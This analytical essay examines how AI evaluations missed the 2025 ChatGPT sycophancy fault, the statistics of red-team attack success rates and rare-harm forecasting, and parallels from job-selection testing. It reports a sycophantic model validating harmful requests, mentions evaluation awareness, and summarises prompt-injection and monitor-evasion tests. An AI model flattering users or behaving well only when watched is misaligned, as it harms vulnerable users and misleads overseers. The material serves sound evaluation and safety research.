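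Adler asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The answer isn't obvious, because sycophancy scores in Gringras's study changed greatly with the answer format and the scaffold. A test of whether a model adopts the user's political opinions might also miss a model that calls every business plan brilliant.

### A trial that rewarded the fault

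In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of users on another version. OpenAI's A/B test was its most realistic check, since people brought their own requests to the actual product. It was also specific to ChatGPT, and the inputs weren't selected to cause failure. By the usual criteria for a representative test, it should have predicted the outcome well.

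The trial failed because OpenAI scored it on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Thumbs-up ratings had also helped to train the update, so the trial partly checked whether training had taught the model to win users' approval.

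OpenAI already had some reason to distrust usage as a sign of quality. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness might cause heavy use rather than result from it, but either way, more frequent use doesn't necessarily mean people are better off.

People may have liked the update in the trial but complained after its release because compliments that are pleasant at first can become grating over many conversations. OpenAI said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so they were not a representative sample. OpenAI's accounts don't include the share of answers that were sycophantic, so there is no failure rate to compare with the results of any of the tests.

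### Doubts without a number

OpenAI calls its expert testers' sessions "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Like red teamers, they can follow up on anything odd, but their sessions produced an impression of the model, and OpenAI doesn't describe them searching systematically for failures or counting them.

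The two accounts of that impression differ. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

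This difference affects how much OpenAI could have done with the warning. A manager can't easily check a feeling that something is off, but a team can build a test for a named fault within days. Suppose the testers had written 200 ordinary requests, each containing a bad idea, and given them to the old and new versions. If the old version praised 10% of the ideas and the new one 30%, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI would then have had a number to weigh against the trial's favourable results. It released the update without one, and later described this as "the wrong call".

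The case therefore supports the fairly narrow claim for testing in context that people who use a product freely can notice a fault nobody thought to test for. Here they did so before release, when the standard evaluations and the trial with a small number of users had given the company no reason to stop.

### How often such doubts are right

Few outsiders would have heard about the testers' warning if ChatGPT's users had liked the update. Nobody has published a count of how often similar doubts come before harmless releases, so testers' warnings may be less reliable than this case suggests.

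False alarms are probably common. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter about how developers train models, odd-feeling models turn up often during development, and it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them. The newsletter also estimates that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. With that many signals, some are likely to look worrying even when the model is fine.

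The reliability of testers' objections depends on how often they object to harmless updates. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault and that testers object to 4 of those. If they also object to 10% of the 95 harmless updates, about 30% of their objections will be right. If they object to half of the harmless updates, only about 8% will be right. The April case is equally consistent with both false-alarm rates.

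Even the lower figure could justify a delay. If a delay lets the company find and fix the fault, delaying every update that testers object to is worthwhile when a faulty release does at least 13 times as much damage as a delay. With the higher figure, the threshold is a little over three times. For a product with 500 million weekly users, a week's delay to investigate a vague complaint may do little harm by comparison, though cancelling the update on the same evidence would be harder to defend.

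The testers may also have missed an earlier fault. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, but chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that testers objected to GG before its release. Perhaps they did and nobody mentioned it. Testers may also notice sudden changes better than gradual ones, because they judge each version against the one they are used to.

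### Harm to users

There is good evidence that the updated model gave harmful answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. The test was in effect red-teaming after release, and it shows that the failure was possible, but not how often it happened or whether the previous version would have done the same.

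HH was available for only about five days, but the evidence of harm to users covers a much longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They don't attribute these cases to HH. One of those who died, the California teenager Adam Raine, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. Sycophantic behaviour also continued after HH was withdrawn, because users were left with GG.

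Case counts can't show how many crises the chatbot caused. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might have been ill even without ChatGPT. To isolate the effect of sycophancy, researchers would need to compare similar people who used more and less sycophantic versions.

Seven lawsuits make stronger claims about what OpenAI knew. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that they were filed on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. GPT-4o first appeared in ChatGPT in May 2024, so this allegation seems to concern the original launch rather than the testers' doubts a year later. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and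 said it was reviewing them.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. These allegations have not been established in court. OpenAI has described the sycophancy as an unintended result of training. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said that no system can be perfect and that it had built strong protections for young users.

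### Release decisions and sycophancy tests since then

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and trial results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes address the specific failures of April 2025, but the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

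OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included scores from a sycophancy test. The test used fixed messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the fixed test gave a good estimate of the improvement in use.

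This is one comparison by one company, but it offers some support for fixed tests with realistic prompts. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could have improved the model's behavior only on the test. Results from live use suggest the improvement was broader, though the scorer may have missed subtler flattery in both settings.

OpenAI's published tests have since shifted towards related harms. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) accompanied new tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), on ChatGPT's new default models, has no separate section on sycophancy. It reports tests in which simulated users adapt to the model's replies during long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

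These tests cover some of the most serious consequences of sycophancy, but a model could pass them all and still praise a terrible business plan. OpenAI may also test for sycophancy without publishing the results. When the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, an OpenAI research lead said the model was less sycophantic, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*.

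Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of real conversations about spirituality with its model Claude and 25% of those about relationships, according to 2026 findings quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic describes these two subjects as exceptions, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate would underestimate the problem for people seeking advice on either one.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, a trial with real users again gave a more favourable result than another check. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the model's messages broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. The trial showed no increase in undesirable answers, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. Unlike the user ratings in April 2025, the trial's measure didn't reward the fault. But the simulated users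 were deliberately difficult, and a trial may include too few comparable conversations to show whether the model had become more dangerous for the people most at risk.

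## What attack success rates and clean results prove about rare harms

A trial with ordinary users can easily miss a rare harm, so developers also attack their systems to look for one. The result is an attack success rate if some attacks work, or a clean result if none do. The success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker had, and a clean result from a few hundred prompts is weak evidence against a harm that would occur once in a thousand requests.

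### When two attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must do so accurately. They point out that nobody would judge a new drug by comparing patients' two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one.

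Researchers who study attacks have made much the same mistake. The inventors of one method reported that it succeeded 89% of the time against the model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method collected 392 answers to each harmful request, eight from each of 49 settings of the model, and submitted the most promising one for scoring. The older method submitted a single answer. An attack with only a 1% chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so these figures can't show which method is better. A fairer test would have given the older method 392 tries too.

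Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no attack and at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the scorer judged at least one answer harmful. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88% against the same model with about 50 tries per request, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scorers, but it is probably a mistake to treat the 88% as a measure of the attacker's skill.

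The setting can matter as much as the number of tries. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through the graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight. Some attacks probably work within a few tries while others hardly ever work, so a buyer can't calculate the 200-try rate from the one-try rate.

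Two red teams may also have different goals. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

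Scoring errors can create a difference where none exists. If a system's true failure rate is α, and the scorer catches a share c of real failures and wrongly flags a share w of safe answers, the reported rate is on average

reported rate = cα + w(1 − α)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both fail half the time and the scorer correctly labels 80% of each system's answers, but the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the scorer catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers.

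When harms are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 answers, and a scorer catches every failure but also flags 1% of safe answers, the reported failure rate will be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. About ten of every eleven reported failures will be false alarms.

A red team can still show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism because an example of a product leaking data is useful even without a rate. The problem arises when a developer uses attack success rates to claim that one product is safer than another, or safer than it was last year.

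### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result should count as evidence between two possible systems, one with a higher failure rate p and a safer one with a lower rate s. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate. A ratio above 1 favours the higher rate, a ratio below 1 favours the lower rate, and a ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence for either.

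If n prompts are independent, the chance that none of them causes a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ for the less safe system and (1 − s)ⁿ for the safer one. The ratio for a clean result is therefore

L(clean) = ((1 − p) / (1 − s))ⁿ

The chance of exactly one failure is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because the failure could occur on any of the n prompts. Dividing by the same expression for the safer system gives

L(one failure) = (p / s) × ((1 − p) / (1 − s))ⁿ⁻¹

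Kaur applies this to 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, and assumes the safer system fails half as often as the other. The table shows the results for a rare harm and a more common one.

| Failure rates compared | Result | Chance with the higher rate | Chance with the lower rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0.5 in 1,000 | No failures | 59% | 77% | 0.77 |
| 1 or 0.5 in 1,000 | One failure | 31% | 20% | 1.54 |
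| 1 or 0.5 in 100 | No failures | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 1 or 0.5 in 100 | One failure | 2.8% | 19% | 0.15 |

For the rare harm, even the less safe system would show no failures 59% of the time. A developer who initially considered the two systems equally likely would put the chance of having the less safe one at 44% after a clean result and 61% after one failure. The failure is stronger evidence than the clean result, but neither comes close to establishing which system the developer has.

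For the more common harm, a clean result is strong evidence of safety. It would reduce the chance of having the less safe system from 50% to about 7%. A single failure would also point towards the safer system, because in 520 prompts the less safe system would fail about five times on average and the safer one between two and three times. A news report that a model had failed a safety test could therefore be describing a reassuring result.

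The clean result and the single failure are equally strong when one ratio is the inverse of the other, for example 0.5 and 2. Let r be the lower rate divided by the higher one. When the rates are small, setting L(clean) × L(one failure) equal to 1 gives

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, one failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the harm rate is about 1.33 in 1,000, where the two ratios are 0.71 and 1.41. One failure is stronger evidence for rarer harms, and a clean result is stronger for more common ones. Above about 2.7 in 1,000, exactly one failure favours the safer system. Doubling the number of prompts halves both rates.

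The ratio is only 1.54 because it is hard to distinguish a system that fails once in 1,000 times from one that fails once in 2,000. If the alternative is a system that fails only once in 10,000 times, the ratio for one failure in 520 prompts is 6.3, while the ratio for a clean result is still only 0.63. A red-team finding is therefore stronger evidence that a product isn't nearly perfect than that it is slightly worse than its rival.

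A single failure is even stronger evidence that the system can produce a harmful output at all. Here the ratio is 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm. If testers reproduce the failure and their procedure has a 5% chance of reporting one from a system incapable of it, the ratio is 20. A clean result has a ratio close to 1 on this question, because a system capable of a very rare failure would probably have passed too.

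### How many clean prompts a rare harm needs

The same formula gives the required test size. The table lists how many prompts a system must pass, with no failures, to reduce by various factors the odds that it is the less safe one, again assuming that the safer one fails half as often.

| Higher failure rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
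| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A regulator who started with even odds and thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the last column. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for a harm that occurs once in 100 requests but far too few for one that occurs once in 10,000.

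Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms, but that developers should stop trying to rule out very rare ones with larger lists of prompts. If a developer can practically run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result could not even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, so the developer would need another kind of evidence.

A clean result still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. After 520 passes, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 0.57% of prompts like those in the test, or one in 174. This is more honest than "we found no failures" and requires no further testing. Companies rarely publish the numbers outsiders need to calculate such limits. In nine public safety documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

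### Attacks that work on everything

How much we can learn about a product from a red team's 90% success rate depends on how often the same attack works against a safe product. Let u be the chance that an attack succeeds against an unsafe product and v the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The likelihood ratio is u/v if the attack succeeds and (1 − u)/(1 − v) if it fails. The next table uses Kaur's hypothetical success rates.

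| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | Ratio if the attack succeeds | Ratio if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

An attack that succeeds equally often against two systems can't help anyone tell them apart. Its success still shows that the tested product can fail, and the developer may well want to fix it, but it is no reason to think that the product is worse than others. CAISI's competition suggests that such attacks exist, because attacks that had beaten robust models were particularly likely to beat weaker ones too.

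An attack that separates safe systems from unsafe ones can provide strong evidence in very few attempts. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, one failed attempt with the attack in the table's top row is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. It would take more than five failed attempts with the attack in the middle row to provide the same amount of evidence.

This is a good argument for skilled, tailored red teaming, but only if the tailoring widens the gap between the two success rates. Testers can estimate u by running their attack on a system known to have the fault, which Kaur calls a positive control. AI companies often build such systems for research, but almost none report how often their red team detects the fault. Estimating v is harder, because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptably safe. If the product behaves well because it detects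 the test (evaluation awareness) and the control doesn't detect it, the red team's failure to break the product is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

How much a result proves also depends on what counts as one attempt. A tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one attack rather than 100 independent ones. To run a second, the red team must start again with another tester or another random starting point. A report of "no failures in 5,000 attempts" could therefore describe 5,000 independent trials or only a handful.

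### Repeated prompts and missing attacks

Benchmark prompts aren't fully independent either, because their makers often write many variations on one template. If the prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 274 independent ones. With this rough correction, the ratio for a clean result on the rare harm rises from 0.77 to about 0.87, which makes the result weaker evidence.

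Testing more prompts of one type can't reveal a failure that only another type would cause. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a commissioned test of its coding agent found no successful attacks in 720 runs. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) recounts that an outside researcher later succeeded in most of a few tries. The 720 runs consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so any limit they put on the success rate applies only to attacks like those 72. With 95% confidence, that rate is below 0.42% if all the runs were independent, or below 4.1% if repeats of a scenario always gave the same result.

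Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had asked real chatbots. The wording of the benchmark prompts was over three times as similar to other benchmark prompts as to the real questions. This is to be expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for anything harmful, and it doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

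### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting only passes and failures discards useful information, because a model that refused a request may have come close to complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred. Many of the researchers work at Anthropic.

Their method relies on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a test that asks it once. But if the test contains several such queries, a much larger set from the same source probably contains some with far higher probabilities. The researchers estimate the probability for every test query, take the ten highest and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries. They assume that

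log(−log Q(n)) = a − b log n

where Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b come from the ten highest test results.

As a simplified example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A product that passed a test of 1,000 queries could therefore receive a few queries in use that make it fail fairly often.

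Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and they compared forecasts from small samples with the results from much larger ones. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast this probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

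Across all sample sizes, including tests of only 100 requests, 72% of the forecasts came that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been wrong by much more. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the test queries instead of just the riskiest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

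The method did better in a smaller test that was closer to real misuse. The researchers collected at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a keyword from useful instructions. Forecasts for the riskiest request were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request would work more than half the time. This test left out substances for which the model already failed that often on a sample of 100 requests, since a developer wouldn't need a forecast for those.

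These results show that a small test can predict the outcome of a larger one that draws queries from the same source, but not that it can predict attacks by real people, who change their approach when an attack fails. Deployment simulation, by contrast, uses real conversations but can't measure very rare failures. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial, which would combine some advantages of both.

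A red team searches for failures directly, whereas forecasting extrapolates from a trend in test queries. A search can find a failure so unusual that no user would ever cause it, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place. A forecast can be wrong if the trend does not continue.

### Later work on rare failures

On real prompts, the trend often doesn't continue. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. They had split the messages at random, so both groups came from the same source.

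Such errors can occur when a type of input is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. If one customer in 5,000 writes in a language that the model handles badly, a test with 500 customers will probably include none of them. The ten riskiest queries in the test will then come from other customers, and no method can infer from those results how the model handles the missing group.

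Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new prompts. On the more realistic toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of only 3.3. The approach could still help a developer who controls the training get more information from safety tests.

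Checking only one answer per request can also miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any attack. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Sampling more answers also changed the models' ranking. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

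With so many answers, a scorer that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced harm even if every answer were safe. Olmo's result shows that the scorer made fewer errors than that on Olmo's answers, but it may have made more on Llama's. The 74% therefore suggests that rare harmful answers are widespread, but the exact figure is uncertain.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated rate for the original is 0.5 divided by 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method,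 called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The same study found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor forecast for another. Angell and colleagues had more success forecasting harm on new queries when they combined estimates from many others. But the method requires altering the model's internal activity, which customers can't do through an app, so it remains mainly useful to developers and to researchers with access to the model itself.

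Other researchers are trying to make such estimates easier to check and less demanding to compute. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but use more of the available computation on partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes better ways to score estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion. A developer could learn more from any of these methods than from a clean result, but they all still need test queries that resemble what people will send.

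### When repairs make good findings look wrong

Repairs before release can make an accurate red team look wrong about which of two products is safer, because a repaired fault, like the one in Microsoft's video-processing product, no longer causes failures. Suppose a red team finds 40 faults in one product and 10 in another, and each fault would cause one complaint if left unrepaired. The first developer repairs 36 faults and the second repairs none, so after release the first product gets 4 complaints and the second gets 10. The red team's counts rank the products in the wrong order, even though every finding was correct.

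Fixed benchmarks have less of this problem if developers don't train on them, because a score rarely identifies a specific fault to repair. A study that simply compared both kinds of test with failures after release could therefore make benchmarks look better just because developers had found the red team's results more useful.

Anthropic has published one measurement of how much repairs can reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Its coding agent has an automatic check that blocks dangerous actions. The testing group Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the check missed. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the improved check with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks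 the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

A forecast for the improved product based on the original 12% would have been about 1.7 times the measured 7%. Yet repairs based on one set of attacks also stopped many others, which suggests that the findings generalized and that the original attacks had revealed a broader weakness. This evidence is fairly limited, since Apollo created both sets and they may have been much alike. Anthropic also warns that the 7% applies to deliberately difficult attacks and shouldn't be taken as the rate in real use.

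A fair test of a red team's predictions would compare them with failures in the version it attacked, or have the team attack again after the last repair. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations came closer to this, because they concerned the models that the company went on to release. Tracking only the faults that a developer left alone would not make the test fair, because developers tend to repair the most serious faults first and mostly leave those they expect to do little harm.

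## How research on job-selection tests answered the same question

The AI studies so far have followed at most a few systems from testing into use. Psychologists who study hiring have far more evidence, from hundreds of studies going back to the 1920s. They give a test to applicants, or more often to current employees, and compare the scores with supervisors' ratings of the same people's work. They use the correlation between the two to estimate the test's predictive validity, which they simply call its validity. They have found that general ability tests predict performance to some extent in most workplaces, and that tests specific to one job usually predict it better.

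### The belief that every workplace needs its own study

From about 1925 until the 1970s, the usual view was that a test's validity depended on the workplace, which psychologists called situational specificity. A clerical test might predict performance at one insurance company but not at another where the jobs looked identical. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*, explain that supporters of this view attributed the variation to differences between jobs too subtle to detect by analysing the work. An employer therefore had to pay for a new study before relying on any test.

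Results varied a great deal. In 16 studies of one clerical test in different organizations, validity ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half of the results were statistically significant.

In 1977, Schmidt and Hunter proposed that much of this variation came from flaws in the studies rather than differences between the workplaces. The main cause was sampling error, the chance variation that comes from studying few people. Studies also differed in how reliable the supervisors' ratings were and in how much the employees' test scores varied. If these flaws explained most of the differences, an employer could rely on results from elsewhere without running a new study. Psychologists call this validity generalization.

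### One true correlation, five different results

If a test's true correlation with job performance is ρ and a study includes N people, the typical error in the measured correlation is about

standard error = (1 − ρ²) / √(N − 1)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.20 in every workplace. With 50 employees at each, the standard error is 0.96 / 7, or about 0.14. The table shows a typical spread of results for five workplaces, from lowest to highest.

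| Workplace | Result with 50 employees | Result with 500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The test works equally well in workplaces A and E, but after a study of 50 employees each, workplace A would probably drop it and workplace E would be very pleased with it. Only about 28% of studies this small would find a statistically significant correlation.

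Schmidt and Hunter estimate how much variation chance should produce, then check how much remains. For the 16 clerical studies, sampling error accounted for 98% of the variation. After they also corrected for unreliable measurement, the average validity was 0.32, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 between organizations.

Researchers have also repeated small studies in a single workplace, where the old theory predicted a stable result. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, report that validity varied about as much there as it usually did between workplaces. In their large collection of studies of clerical jobs, sampling error and other statistical flaws explained 82% of the variation on average. Schmidt, who helped to invent the method, and his colleagues suspect that uncorrected problems, such as typing errors in the data, explain most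 of the rest, but some of it could equally be a real effect of the workplace. In a separate review that corrected for sample size, Schmitt (1984) found that much of the variation remained unexplained.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of requests in each of five products, and testers try 50 requests per product. They could easily measure 4% in one product and 16% in another and wrongly conclude that the setting matters. Correlations across a few models are even less certain. For the nine models that Lum and colleagues compared on writing tasks, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.35, so some of the disagreement between bedtime stories and language exercises may be noise. But chance is unlikely to explain the 7-point drop that Gringras found with map-reduce, because that study had about 60,000 answers.

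### Questionnaires worded for work

Johnson and Schneider describe the validity of ability tests as highly generalizable, but say that the validity of personality measures tends to depend on the situation. For example, Judge and Zapata found that all five main personality traits predicted performance better in jobs with less structured work, where employees have more room to act on their own inclinations.

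One response is to ask people what they are like at work instead of in general. *Improving personality and interest measurement for purposes of selection and assessment* (Holtrop, 2016) describes three ways to do this, with examples from education. The test's author can instruct people to think about school, add a tag to each statement ("I am a busy person at school"), or rewrite the statement completely ("People think I study hard"). The idea is that people behave more consistently within one setting than across settings.

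*A matter of context* (Shaffer and Postlethwaite, 2012) combined the results of many studies to compare general questionnaires with ones worded for a specific setting. According to Holtrop, this meta-analysis covered 86 studies and confirmed that the added context improved prediction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average validities for both kinds of questionnaire. The last two columns show the level that validity should exceed in about 90% of settings.

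| Trait | General, average | Worded for work, average | General, 90% of settings | Worded for work, 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Openness to experience | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The work-worded questionnaires had higher average validity for every trait, and their results also generalized better across workplaces. An employer could not be confident that a general measure of extraversion would predict anything, but the work-worded version was useful almost everywhere. A context-specific test can therefore also generalize well. "At work" is a fairly broad context, and the same questionnaire can be used for both accountants and nurses.

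The gain is less certain for conscientiousness, the trait with the highest average. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) reanalysed Shaffer and Postlethwaite's data on it. Before correction for unreliable measurement, the average correlation was 0.15 in 91 samples with general questionnaires and 0.19 in 22 samples with work-worded ones. The difference had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. In journal articles, both kinds of questionnaire averaged 0.19. The difference came from studies published elsewhere or not at all, and only seven of those samples used work-worded questionnaires. Kepes and McDaniel estimate that the literature overstates the validity of conscientiousness by around 30%, mainly because small correlations are less likely to appear in journals.

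More thorough rewording seems to help more. In *A matter of context*, Holtrop, Born and colleagues (2014) gave students general, tagged and fully rewritten questionnaires, and validity increased at each step. A later review, *Consequences of adding context in personality assessment* (2025), reports that gains tend to be smallest when only the instructions change and largest when every statement is rewritten. If AI tests work the same way, adding "you are a bank's assistant" to a standard prompt would help less than writing new prompts based on what the bank's customers ask.

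### The 2022 revision

A 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter was the standard summary of the field for over two decades. It estimated the validity of general ability tests at 0.51, about as high as that of the best job-specific tests. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that this estimate and several others were too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction.

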